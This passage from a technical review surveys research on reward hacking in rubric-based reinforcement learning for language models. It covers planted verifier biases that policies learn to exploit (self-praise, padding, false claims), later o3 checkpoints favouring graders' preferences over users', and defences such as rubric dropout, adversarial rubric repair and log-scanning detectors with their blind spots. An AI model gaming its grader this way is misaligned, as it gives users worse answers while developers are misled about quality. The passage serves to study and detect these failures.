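In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors a verifier will make, so it is hard to say when exploitation begins. Researchers led by a group at Tsinghua University avoided this problem by creating the error themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experimental setup called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against its rubric, and another looks for a particular feature that has nothing to do with the rubric:

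training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets half its rubric and has the feature therefore earns 1.0, as much as a perfect response without it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct. For each dataset they tried four features: particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the training reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. Because the exact thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and used the most frequent result.

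Exploitation began in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

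An odds ratio above 1 means that, during the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in good responses (those with a rubric score above 0.5) than in poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common. For example, if 10% of good responses and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.54.

Policies generally found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that accompanies good answers spreads with them, because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring response. Self-praise appeared more often in poor responses, so rewarding better answers initially worked against it.

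This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the pattern is imperfect because the third-earliest case has the highest odds ratio. Even the features that policies found quickly had little or no association with good answers. How often a feature appears at the start probably matters too, as Lyu and colleagues found with mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without exploitation to the rarity of the rewarded features, which were a warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

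Exploitation also began sooner when the bonus was larger. When the researchers rewarded particular words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Real verifiers may have weaker or less consistent biases than these, so models might take longer to find them.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, except with the three-part format, apparently because that was hard for the small model to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format only 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time.

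### What the policy loses

Chasing the bonus also made the policies worse at the tasks they were supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, a separate instruction-following test, and the HealthBench policies on HealthBench:

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
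| Particular words rewarded | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise rewarded | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Three-part format rewarded | 27.3 | No exploitation |
| Warm tone rewarded | No exploitation | 43.2 |

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage, and both policies ended up scoring well below the untrained model. On HealthBench, rewarding particular words or a warm tone mostly reduced the benefit of training. A bias that looks harmless can therefore remove much of the benefit of training, even if the model doesn't end up worse than it started.

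Another language-model test could easily have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the policy trained without an added bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the habits that the biased reward had taught.

The "clean" rubric score in CHERRL also comes from a language model, so it only approximates quality. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to support the main findings, though a larger check by outside graders would be more convincing.

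The policies in these experiments learned particular habits, but a more capable model may learn to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained them to believe that graders preferred one behavior and users or developers preferred another. On some coding and honesty tests, the later checkpoints chose the graders' preferred behavior more often. The original run had no safety training, and the experiment didn't isolate rubrics as the cause.

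## What goes wrong when the verifier is right but the rubric is incomplete?

A model can earn a higher rubric score and give worse answers even if the verifier judges every criterion correctly. This happens when training damages something the rubric doesn't mention, such as accuracy or focus. In one medical experiment, leading language models usually preferred the trained model's answers when judging with the rubric, but the untrained model's answers when judging without it. It is less clear how often this happens with expert-written rubrics.

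### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policy they had trained with the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts. The three models from their reference panel compared the answers both with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, the judges saw each pair in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7.

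With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric show what they disliked:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
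| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The training verifier's mistakes can't explain this reversal, because the panel also preferred the trained model when applying the rubric. But quality fell less with a better verifier. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of the two. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

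### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics have too many criteria for what a response should include and too few for what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two main groups. A response meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a fact or a warning, and an absence criterion by avoiding an error or an unwanted feature.

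| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Names or lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
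| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was in safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor. But judges who had no rubric rated the trained model's answers slightly lower for safety, so the extra warnings don't seem to have made the answers safer.

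The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the main facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might be wrong, padded or off the point. HealthBench's physicians wrote a more balanced set, in which presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%.

An invented example shows how a false statement can earn points without a single wrong verdict. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a sprained ankle asks how to protect their stomach. The rubric has four criteria:

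| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take ibuprofen with food | 5 | Met | Met |
| Names black stools as a warning sign | 5 | Met | Met |
| Discusses another painkiller | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Doesn't recommend exceeding the dose on the label | 1 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **11 ÷ 15 = 0.73** | **15 ÷ 15 = 1.00** |

The longer answer adds one sentence to the short one: "You could switch to aspirin, which is gentler on the stomach." This is dangerous advice because aspirin can also cause stomach bleeding. But the sentence discusses another painkiller, so the verifier correctly marks the third criterion as met. A true sentence about acetaminophen would have earned the same four points.

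Suppose the lab adds a criterion against false medical claims, with a weight of 1. The short answer now gets 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, and the longer one gets 15 ÷ 16, or 0.94, because the false sentence gains four points and loses one. The short answer would win only if the new criterion had a weight above 4 and the verifier detected that the claim is false.

Rewording the third criterion as "Says that acetaminophen is gentler on the stomach" would also solve this problem. About half the weight in the medical rubrics is already on specific facts like this. However, a response can state the required fact, then add a false explanation, and lose no points unless another criterion covers the explanation.

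### Longer answers with more false claims

The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Meeting absence criteria was almost unrelated to length.

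Answers that met more presence criteria also made more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was essentially unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). The answers most likely contained more errors mainly because they said more. A patient still has more false statements to act on, but this is a different problem from a model getting a larger share of its claims wrong.

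Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a more extreme version. They trained the same small model on the same medical prompts and rubrics, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the verifier. The trained model's answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. The decline was milder in science, where the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons.

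In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine might help. The trained model gives a reasonable answer and signs off as Qwen. It then starts again with more detail, signs off again, and repeats this once more before moving on to "Detailed Medication Guidance". By then it has recommended the antihistamine cetirizine three times. Repeating a fact doesn't earn its points twice, but it may not lose any points under this rubric, and each new attempt is another chance to include something the rubric rewards.

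The other example is a calculus problem about the work a force does on a particle moving around a circle. The trained model correctly calculates 2π, then adds a verification step that wrongly describes the force as conservative, which would make the work around any closed path zero. The response notes the contradiction, explains it away and repeats 2π. It would still meet a criterion that checks the final answer, but a student who read the whole response would learn something false.

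### Do the judges simply dislike long answers?

The judges without a rubric followed instructions that were reasonable for medical advice but made long answers likely to lose. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so that an answer with one or two got a 5 and an answer with five or more got a 1. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating.

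Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, so their result doesn't show whether different instructions would change the outcome. They tried another set only on models trained with other rewards.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a better test. Two models compared answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B and from versions trained on weighted sums of criteria. Their instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and unnecessary length. The table shows how often each judge chose the trained model, leaving out ties and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict:

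| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% |
| Writing | 100% | 98.6% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model and Luna preferred the untrained one, based on the same answers. DeepSeek did detect the padding. When it graded repetition and unnecessary material as a separate criterion, the trained model's science answers almost never passed, while 35% to 42% of the untrained model's did. In its overall judgment, DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, unlike Luna.

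A judgment made without a rubric depends on how much the judge values completeness, so it doesn't measure true quality. People also differ in how much completeness they want. A researcher may want every relevant detail, whereas someone with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance.

The medical result is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because the medical policy also did much worse on the physicians' separate criteria described earlier. Length alone doesn't explain the lower score. Halving the maximum response length during training made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on those criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1.

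### Is the shortage of absence criteria the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Answers grew longer, met more presence criteria and got worse ratings during the same training run, but that doesn't prove the balance of criteria was the cause. They suggest testing this by changing the weights, and two later studies did so.

Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria. The trained model's win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test prompts but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Its answers stayed about the same length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless medical tests. Its model scored 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, no better than the 26.0 with the original weights.

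Adding missing criteria had mixed results. Ryu and colleagues added one criterion against unnecessary content and another against false claims. The win rate then rose to 18.5% on HealthBench but reached only 4.3% on the medical test prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a single criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss.

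These experiments support the idea that the rubrics were missing something, but they are evidence against the simpler explanation that absence criteria had too little weight. One possible reason is that under GRPO, a criterion's weight has no effect when every response in a group fails it, which may happen if they all contain padding.

An older result from Gunjal and colleagues also suggests that negative criteria, or pitfalls, may matter less than expected. In the first version of their paper, a model trained without pitfalls scored 38.4% on HealthBench, and one trained with the complete rubrics scored 37.2%. In the later version, the two scores were the same. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble writing useful pitfalls because predicting which mistakes the policy will make often takes human expertise. Penalizing a vague or irrelevant pitfall does little to reduce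 the policy's real mistakes.

The experiment is also limited as a test of absence criteria, for two reasons. The verifier gave each response one overall rating, so it could have marked down an error that no criterion mentioned. The benchmark was HealthBench, where most of the points come from including things. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy also improved on HealthBench, while judges rated its answers less accurate and less focused. A model trained without pitfall criteria could get worse in the same way without losing many points.

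How a lab uses a rubric also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained another model to imitate RubricHub's best-of-six responses, and it scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. An incomplete rubric can apparently still pick a good answer from a few that a strong model wrote normally. It becomes a problem when training repeatedly rewards a policy for whatever raises the score.

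### Do expert rubrics have the same problem?

All the medical policies that got worse in these studies had trained on synthetic rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, and found a weaker version of the same pattern. On the 718 prompts where the judges had a clear preference both with and without the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 68% when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 57% when they didn't. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, factual correctness by 0.42 and conciseness by 1.38.

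The policy was the same one, trained on synthetic rubrics, so this doesn't show that expert rubrics are safer for training. The physicians' criteria could affect only the comparisons that used them, so the smaller decline in the ratings made without a rubric must have another cause. That cause is probably the different prompts, which produced shorter answers (3,444 characters on average after training).

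*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, provides the best evidence that expert rubrics can avoid the growth in length. In a demonstration, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on some of AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, using the experts' own criteria. On 81 other prompts, the average rubric score rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, while responses became a third shorter. However, the researchers used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would on new prompts. They also don't report a comparison of overall quality judged without the rubric.

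Instruction-following rubrics may be better protected against padding because users often ask for a particular length or format. The Ozarks rubric allows at most three short paragraphs per hike, so a reply would lose points for rambling but not for describing a trail falsely.

Expert rubrics leave things out too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* added criteria as training went on, which improved results by up to 8 points over training on human-written rubrics alone. HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria suggests that physicians' rubrics cover more potential mistakes than a language model's do, but physicians can't anticipate habits that a policy hasn't developed yet.

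Human judgments could settle much of this, but few suitable ones exist. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that researchers have lacked rubric scores and direct preferences from the same experts on the same tasks. A lab that buys rubrics could collect both fairly cheaply. It could ask some of the experts who wrote the rubrics to choose between responses from before and after training, without looking at the rubric or knowing which model wrote which response.

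## What reduces these failures, and how can they be detected?

A lab can make a fixed rubric harder to exploit, repair it before training, or add criteria during training. All three approaches have produced better models in experiments, but there is less evidence that they prevent reward hacking. Labs therefore also need to detect when a model stops improving. This takes more than one test, because some tests reveal verifier errors and others reveal an incomplete rubric.

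### Rewarding only part of the rubric at a time

With a fixed rubric, a shortcut that works once will work at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a way to make shortcuts less dependable. At each step, a program removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

R = Σ mᵢwᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ mᵢwᵢ

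Here mᵢ is 1 if the program keeps criterion i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and verdict, as before. The program makes a new random choice at the next step. All sixteen responses to a prompt share the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another, and the comparison would mean little if some responses had easier criteria than others.

Dropout removes deserved credit as often as false credit, so on average it favors neither. Its effect comes from making rewards less steady when they depend on few criteria. Suppose two responses each lead the rest of their group by five points, one because of a single five-point criterion and the other because of five one-point criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first response loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Training should then move more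 slowly toward responses that depend on one trick than toward responses that are better in many ways.

The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropping criteria also has a drawback, because the single five-point criterion might check whether a drug dose is correct. The researchers suggest exempting criteria that are too important to drop, but haven't tested this.

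They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, or on ResearchQA. The table gives the largest model's best score and its average over steps 400 to 600, after the scores had peaked:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
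|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

In science, dropping half the criteria also reduced false credit from 37.3% of all criteria to 29.5%. Dropping 60%, tested only in medicine, did slightly worse than dropping none.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a lab that doesn't know when to stop training.

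The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers repeated ordinary dropout in only one case, the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second. The model trained without dropout scored 23.2%, so the three-point gain disappeared in the repeat. The gains of six or seven points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

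Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. One medical prompt is a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its sixteen criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after age five. If each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time, so the reward usually still includes that requirement. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. The largest model scored 0.8 points higher in medicine and 1.5 points higher in science with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout.

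Dropout needs no extra verifier calls, because the verifier already grades the whole rubric in one call. The block version adds only one round of sorting before training.

However, dropout can't supply a missing criterion or correct a bad one. The nursemaid's elbow rubric also rewards using each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice, which doesn't help readers. With dropout, training would still reward this repetition, but less often. The researchers graded responses only with rubrics, so their results don't show whether dropout helps with flaws that rubrics miss.

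An alternative, POW3R, gives more weight to the most informative criteria, which are those on which a group's responses differ. In medicine, it scored 27.0% late in training, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. This is only weak evidence against the method because it comes from one run of a simplified version.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A lab can also look for loopholes before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a procedure for doing this with synthetic rubrics:

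1. A language model drafts a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacking model writes a response that should earn full marks but fails the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
3. The verifier grades the response. The attack counts only if the response meets every criterion.
4. A judging model that sees neither the rubric nor the scores confirms that the defect is real and serious.
5. A repairing model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
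6. The verifier grades the response again and must now fail it on at least one criterion. A reviewing model also checks that the repair has kept the other valid criteria.

The procedure runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. In the earlier example about ibuprofen, the attacking model might write the answer that recommends aspirin. The repair could then require the alternative painkiller to be gentler on the stomach. *PReMISE* also uses adversarial responses to test individual criteria, but this procedure tests the whole rubric at once, which can expose problems that no criterion covers.

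The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with a known better response:

| How the model produced the rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Wrote it directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised it after describing possible defects, without writing responses | 71.7% |
| Revised it using high-scoring responses without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Full procedure | 77.1% |

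Both the deliberate defects and the actual responses seem to matter. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, whereas the sales-email rubric grew from seven to thirty.

Using a better model to write the rubrics can still improve them more than the attacks do. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the procedure raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, while GLM-5.1's first drafts already reached 85.4%. The procedure raised GLM-5.1's accuracy only to 86.3%.

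Training on the repaired rubrics also produced better models. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 prompts from real users. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, began with a length-adjusted win rate of 28.9% against a reference model on AlpacaEval. Training with directly written rubrics raised this to 30.2%, and repaired ones raised it to 33.6%. The AlpacaEval judge compares whole responses without using the training rubrics, so the result is encouraging evidence that the repairs filled real gaps. But the researchers didn't measure false credit during training or check whether quality eventually fell, so the evidence about reward hacking is indirect.

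Another approach is to refine a rubric by studying what separates several good responses. This could help late in training, when most responses score well and a crude rubric can't tell the excellent ones from the rest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, ChasingTail, which chose correctly in 74.0% of pairs. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with ChasingTail won 40.0% of comparisons, compared with 39.6% for repaired rubrics. After the adjustment for length, ChasingTail's win rate was lower, at 31.9% compared with 33.6%.

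Attacking a rubric takes many model calls per prompt, but a lab has to make them only once. The main limitation is that the attacking model may miss loopholes that the policy then finds during training. A repaired rubric still depends on a verifier that makes mistakes.

### Adding criteria during training

Another way to find missing criteria is to study the policy's responses as they change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method from Scale AI that starts with human-written rubrics. At each training step, the current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.

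OpenAI's o3-mini then compares eight pairs of responses and turns important differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric and calculates the reward. Some of the new criteria address padding directly, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The researchers also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose a response's true value is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, but the rubric includes only some of them. Then:

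size of the error in the training update ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

C depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this upper limit. The result assumes that the verifier grades correctly and that the new criterion matters.

One of the paper's own examples shows how the second assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. The researchers say that a better answer would add that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion rewarding that addition would reward a mistake.

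They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 scientific ones. The last column below comes from the scientific training, and the others from the everyday training:

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
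| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the untrained policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Comparing pairs of responses worked better than studying responses one at a time or adding the same general criteria to every rubric. But the largest gain over human-written rubrics alone, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it may reflect a preference for longer answers.

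Expert rubrics don't seem to prevent the growth in length seen with synthetic ones. In the study in the second row, training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 16 points but didn't improve the length-adjusted rate. Human-written rubrics still did better than o3-mini's synthetic ones on seven of the study's nine measures, all but GPQA-Diamond and the length-adjusted win rate. They had no such advantage in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment.

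This method takes more work than dropout because the comparisons continue throughout training. Three passes over the 1,500 everyday prompts require about 36,000 comparisons. The method also makes rubrics longer, which helps with incomplete rubrics but may lead to more verifier errors.

*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an assistant that searches the web and cites evidence for its claims. Updating the criteria may be especially useful here, since a rubric's author can't know in advance what the searches will find. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a summary of a conference talk, claims that updating rubrics during training reduces reward hacking, but gives no figures.

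### Comparing the policy with itself

Even with a better rubric, a lab has to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

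Δ = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

ℓ is the average log probability that the policy gives to the tokens in a response. If ℓ is −0.55 without the rubric and −0.40 with it, Δ is −0.15, and each token is typically about 14% less probable when the policy can't see the rubric.

If training teaches the policy to do what the rubric describes, the policy should become more likely to write such responses without seeing the rubric, and Δ should rise toward zero. If the policy is learning to exploit the verifier instead, Δ should stall or fall.

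This works only if the responses written with the rubric remain good, as they did when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The reference panel scored the medical ones between 75% and 83% throughout training, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 38%. The untrained model already scored 75% when it could see the rubric, so it could meet most of the criteria when told what they were.

In each of the four main runs, Δ and the panel's score rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Their peaks were within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, Δ therefore indicated when to stop training, which the training reward had not done.

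The researchers also measured how much quality a lab would lose by choosing a checkpoint this way. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and medical policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the highest Δ was at most 0.13 points below the best one by the panel's score. Choosing by training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The benefit was therefore small in these runs, though it could be larger where quality falls more steeply. A lab using the measure during training would have to wait after each apparent peak to see whether Δ rises again.

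The measure's main weakness is that it misses problems the rubric doesn't cover. When GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, Δ kept rising until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Δ compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the same rubric, so if the rubric doesn't cover padding, the policy can become more long-winded while Δ improves.

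### Searching the training logs

A more direct approach is to look for suspicious patterns in what the policy writes. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent for this and tested it on CHERRL, where they had planted a known bias. The agent gets the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but isn't told which part of a score came from the planted bias.

It compares early and late responses, looks for a habit that has spread, and writes small programs to measure how common the habit is. It then narrows down when the habit took hold and reports a training step with supporting evidence. The table shows its results with the model Qwen3.5-plus on the six runs in which exploitation occurred:

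| Run | Step when exploitation began | Plausible range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

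The agent found exploitation in every run, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where the habit spread gradually, but the estimate for that run was still within the plausible range. Simpler monitors, which examined the policy's reasoning and answers at sixteen fixed points, missed three of the six cases. The agent cost about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose tool, cost $1.56 per run with Claude Opus and was less accurate.

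The agent's false-alarm rate is unknown because every run in the test contained exploitation. Wang and colleagues had two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, but they didn't use them to test the agent. A lab that paused training for every alarm would need to know how often runs without exploitation trigger one. Two of the agent's six estimates of when exploitation began were too early, by five and six steps. Other detectors were early by much more, including Claude Code with Claude Haiku, which dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench about 300 steps too early.

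The agent can also misidentify the cause even when it gets the timing right. In the warm-tone run, it blamed responses for being padded with comments about themselves. A lab that acted on this diagnosis might add a criterion against such comments and leave the real bias in place.

The agent also had an easier task than it would in live use, because it could read the complete logs after training. Self-praise and fixed formats also leave visible patterns, whereas ordinary false credit for incomplete or vague answers may be much harder to find. The agent might notice padding that an incomplete rubric encourages, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

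### Testing with other graders

The most informative checks use graders that have no influence on training. A stronger verifier can apply the same rubric, a judge can compare responses without it, and people can review some of the results. The pattern of their scores helps identify the problem:

| Training verifier's score | Stronger verifier's score, same rubric | Judge's rating without the rubric | Likely explanation |
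|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Any | Verifier errors |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Incomplete rubric |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, or a flaw that all the graders miss |

A stronger verifier is usually too expensive to grade every training response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, but Yang, Guo and colleagues could still use it every 20 steps. At step 600 of the science runs, GPT-4o-mini passed 89.5% of criteria without dropout and 88.3% with half the criteria dropped. Sonnet reversed the order, passing 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it.

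The change in the gap between the two verifiers' scores matters more than the gap's size. If one verifier is always ten points stricter, the gap stays at ten points, so a constant difference in strictness can't explain why the training verifier's score rises while the stronger one's falls. The stronger verifier could still become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, so a lab should read some of the responses the two disagree on.

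A judge that doesn't see the rubric can catch padding or false claims that the rubric's criteria don't cover. Such judges can disagree about how much completeness matters, so a lab should decide what it wants from an answer before training starts and use the same judge instructions for every checkpoint.

People are the best check on flaws that language models share, but they need a clear question. In CHERRL, five of the researchers independently looked for a planted habit in 120 responses, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 70.8% of the responses, and at least four agreed on 84.2%. But they knew which habit to look for, so the result doesn't show that people would notice an unexpected one. When a rubric is incomplete, blind comparisons by experts are more useful, because an expert can reject a response for a reason the rubric omits.

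### What a seller can deliver

A company that sells fixed rubrics could attack each one with bad responses before delivery, in addition to calibrating it against a verifier as Surge does. It could also group near-duplicate criteria and mark any criteria that training should never drop, so that a lab could use dropout without further help from the seller. The attack-and-repair method has been tested only on synthetic rubrics, so a seller should have an expert approve any change to a human-written one.

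Rubric updates during training are harder to buy, because the supplier needs the policy's latest responses, which labs may not want to share with a company that also works for their competitors. Labs can generate new criteria themselves with a language model, but then they lose some of the independent expert judgment they paid for. They also have to choose and test the verifier themselves, whether they use a stronger existing model or train their own, as Meta did.

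As a compromise, the lab could send the seller's experts only a small sample of responses from several checkpoints for blind comparison. If a comparison takes ten minutes, 200 of them would cost about $4,200 at the earlier estimate of $127 an hour. The experts could also explain any choice that contradicts the rubric score. The lab could turn their explanations into new criteria and test these on fresh responses before using them in training.
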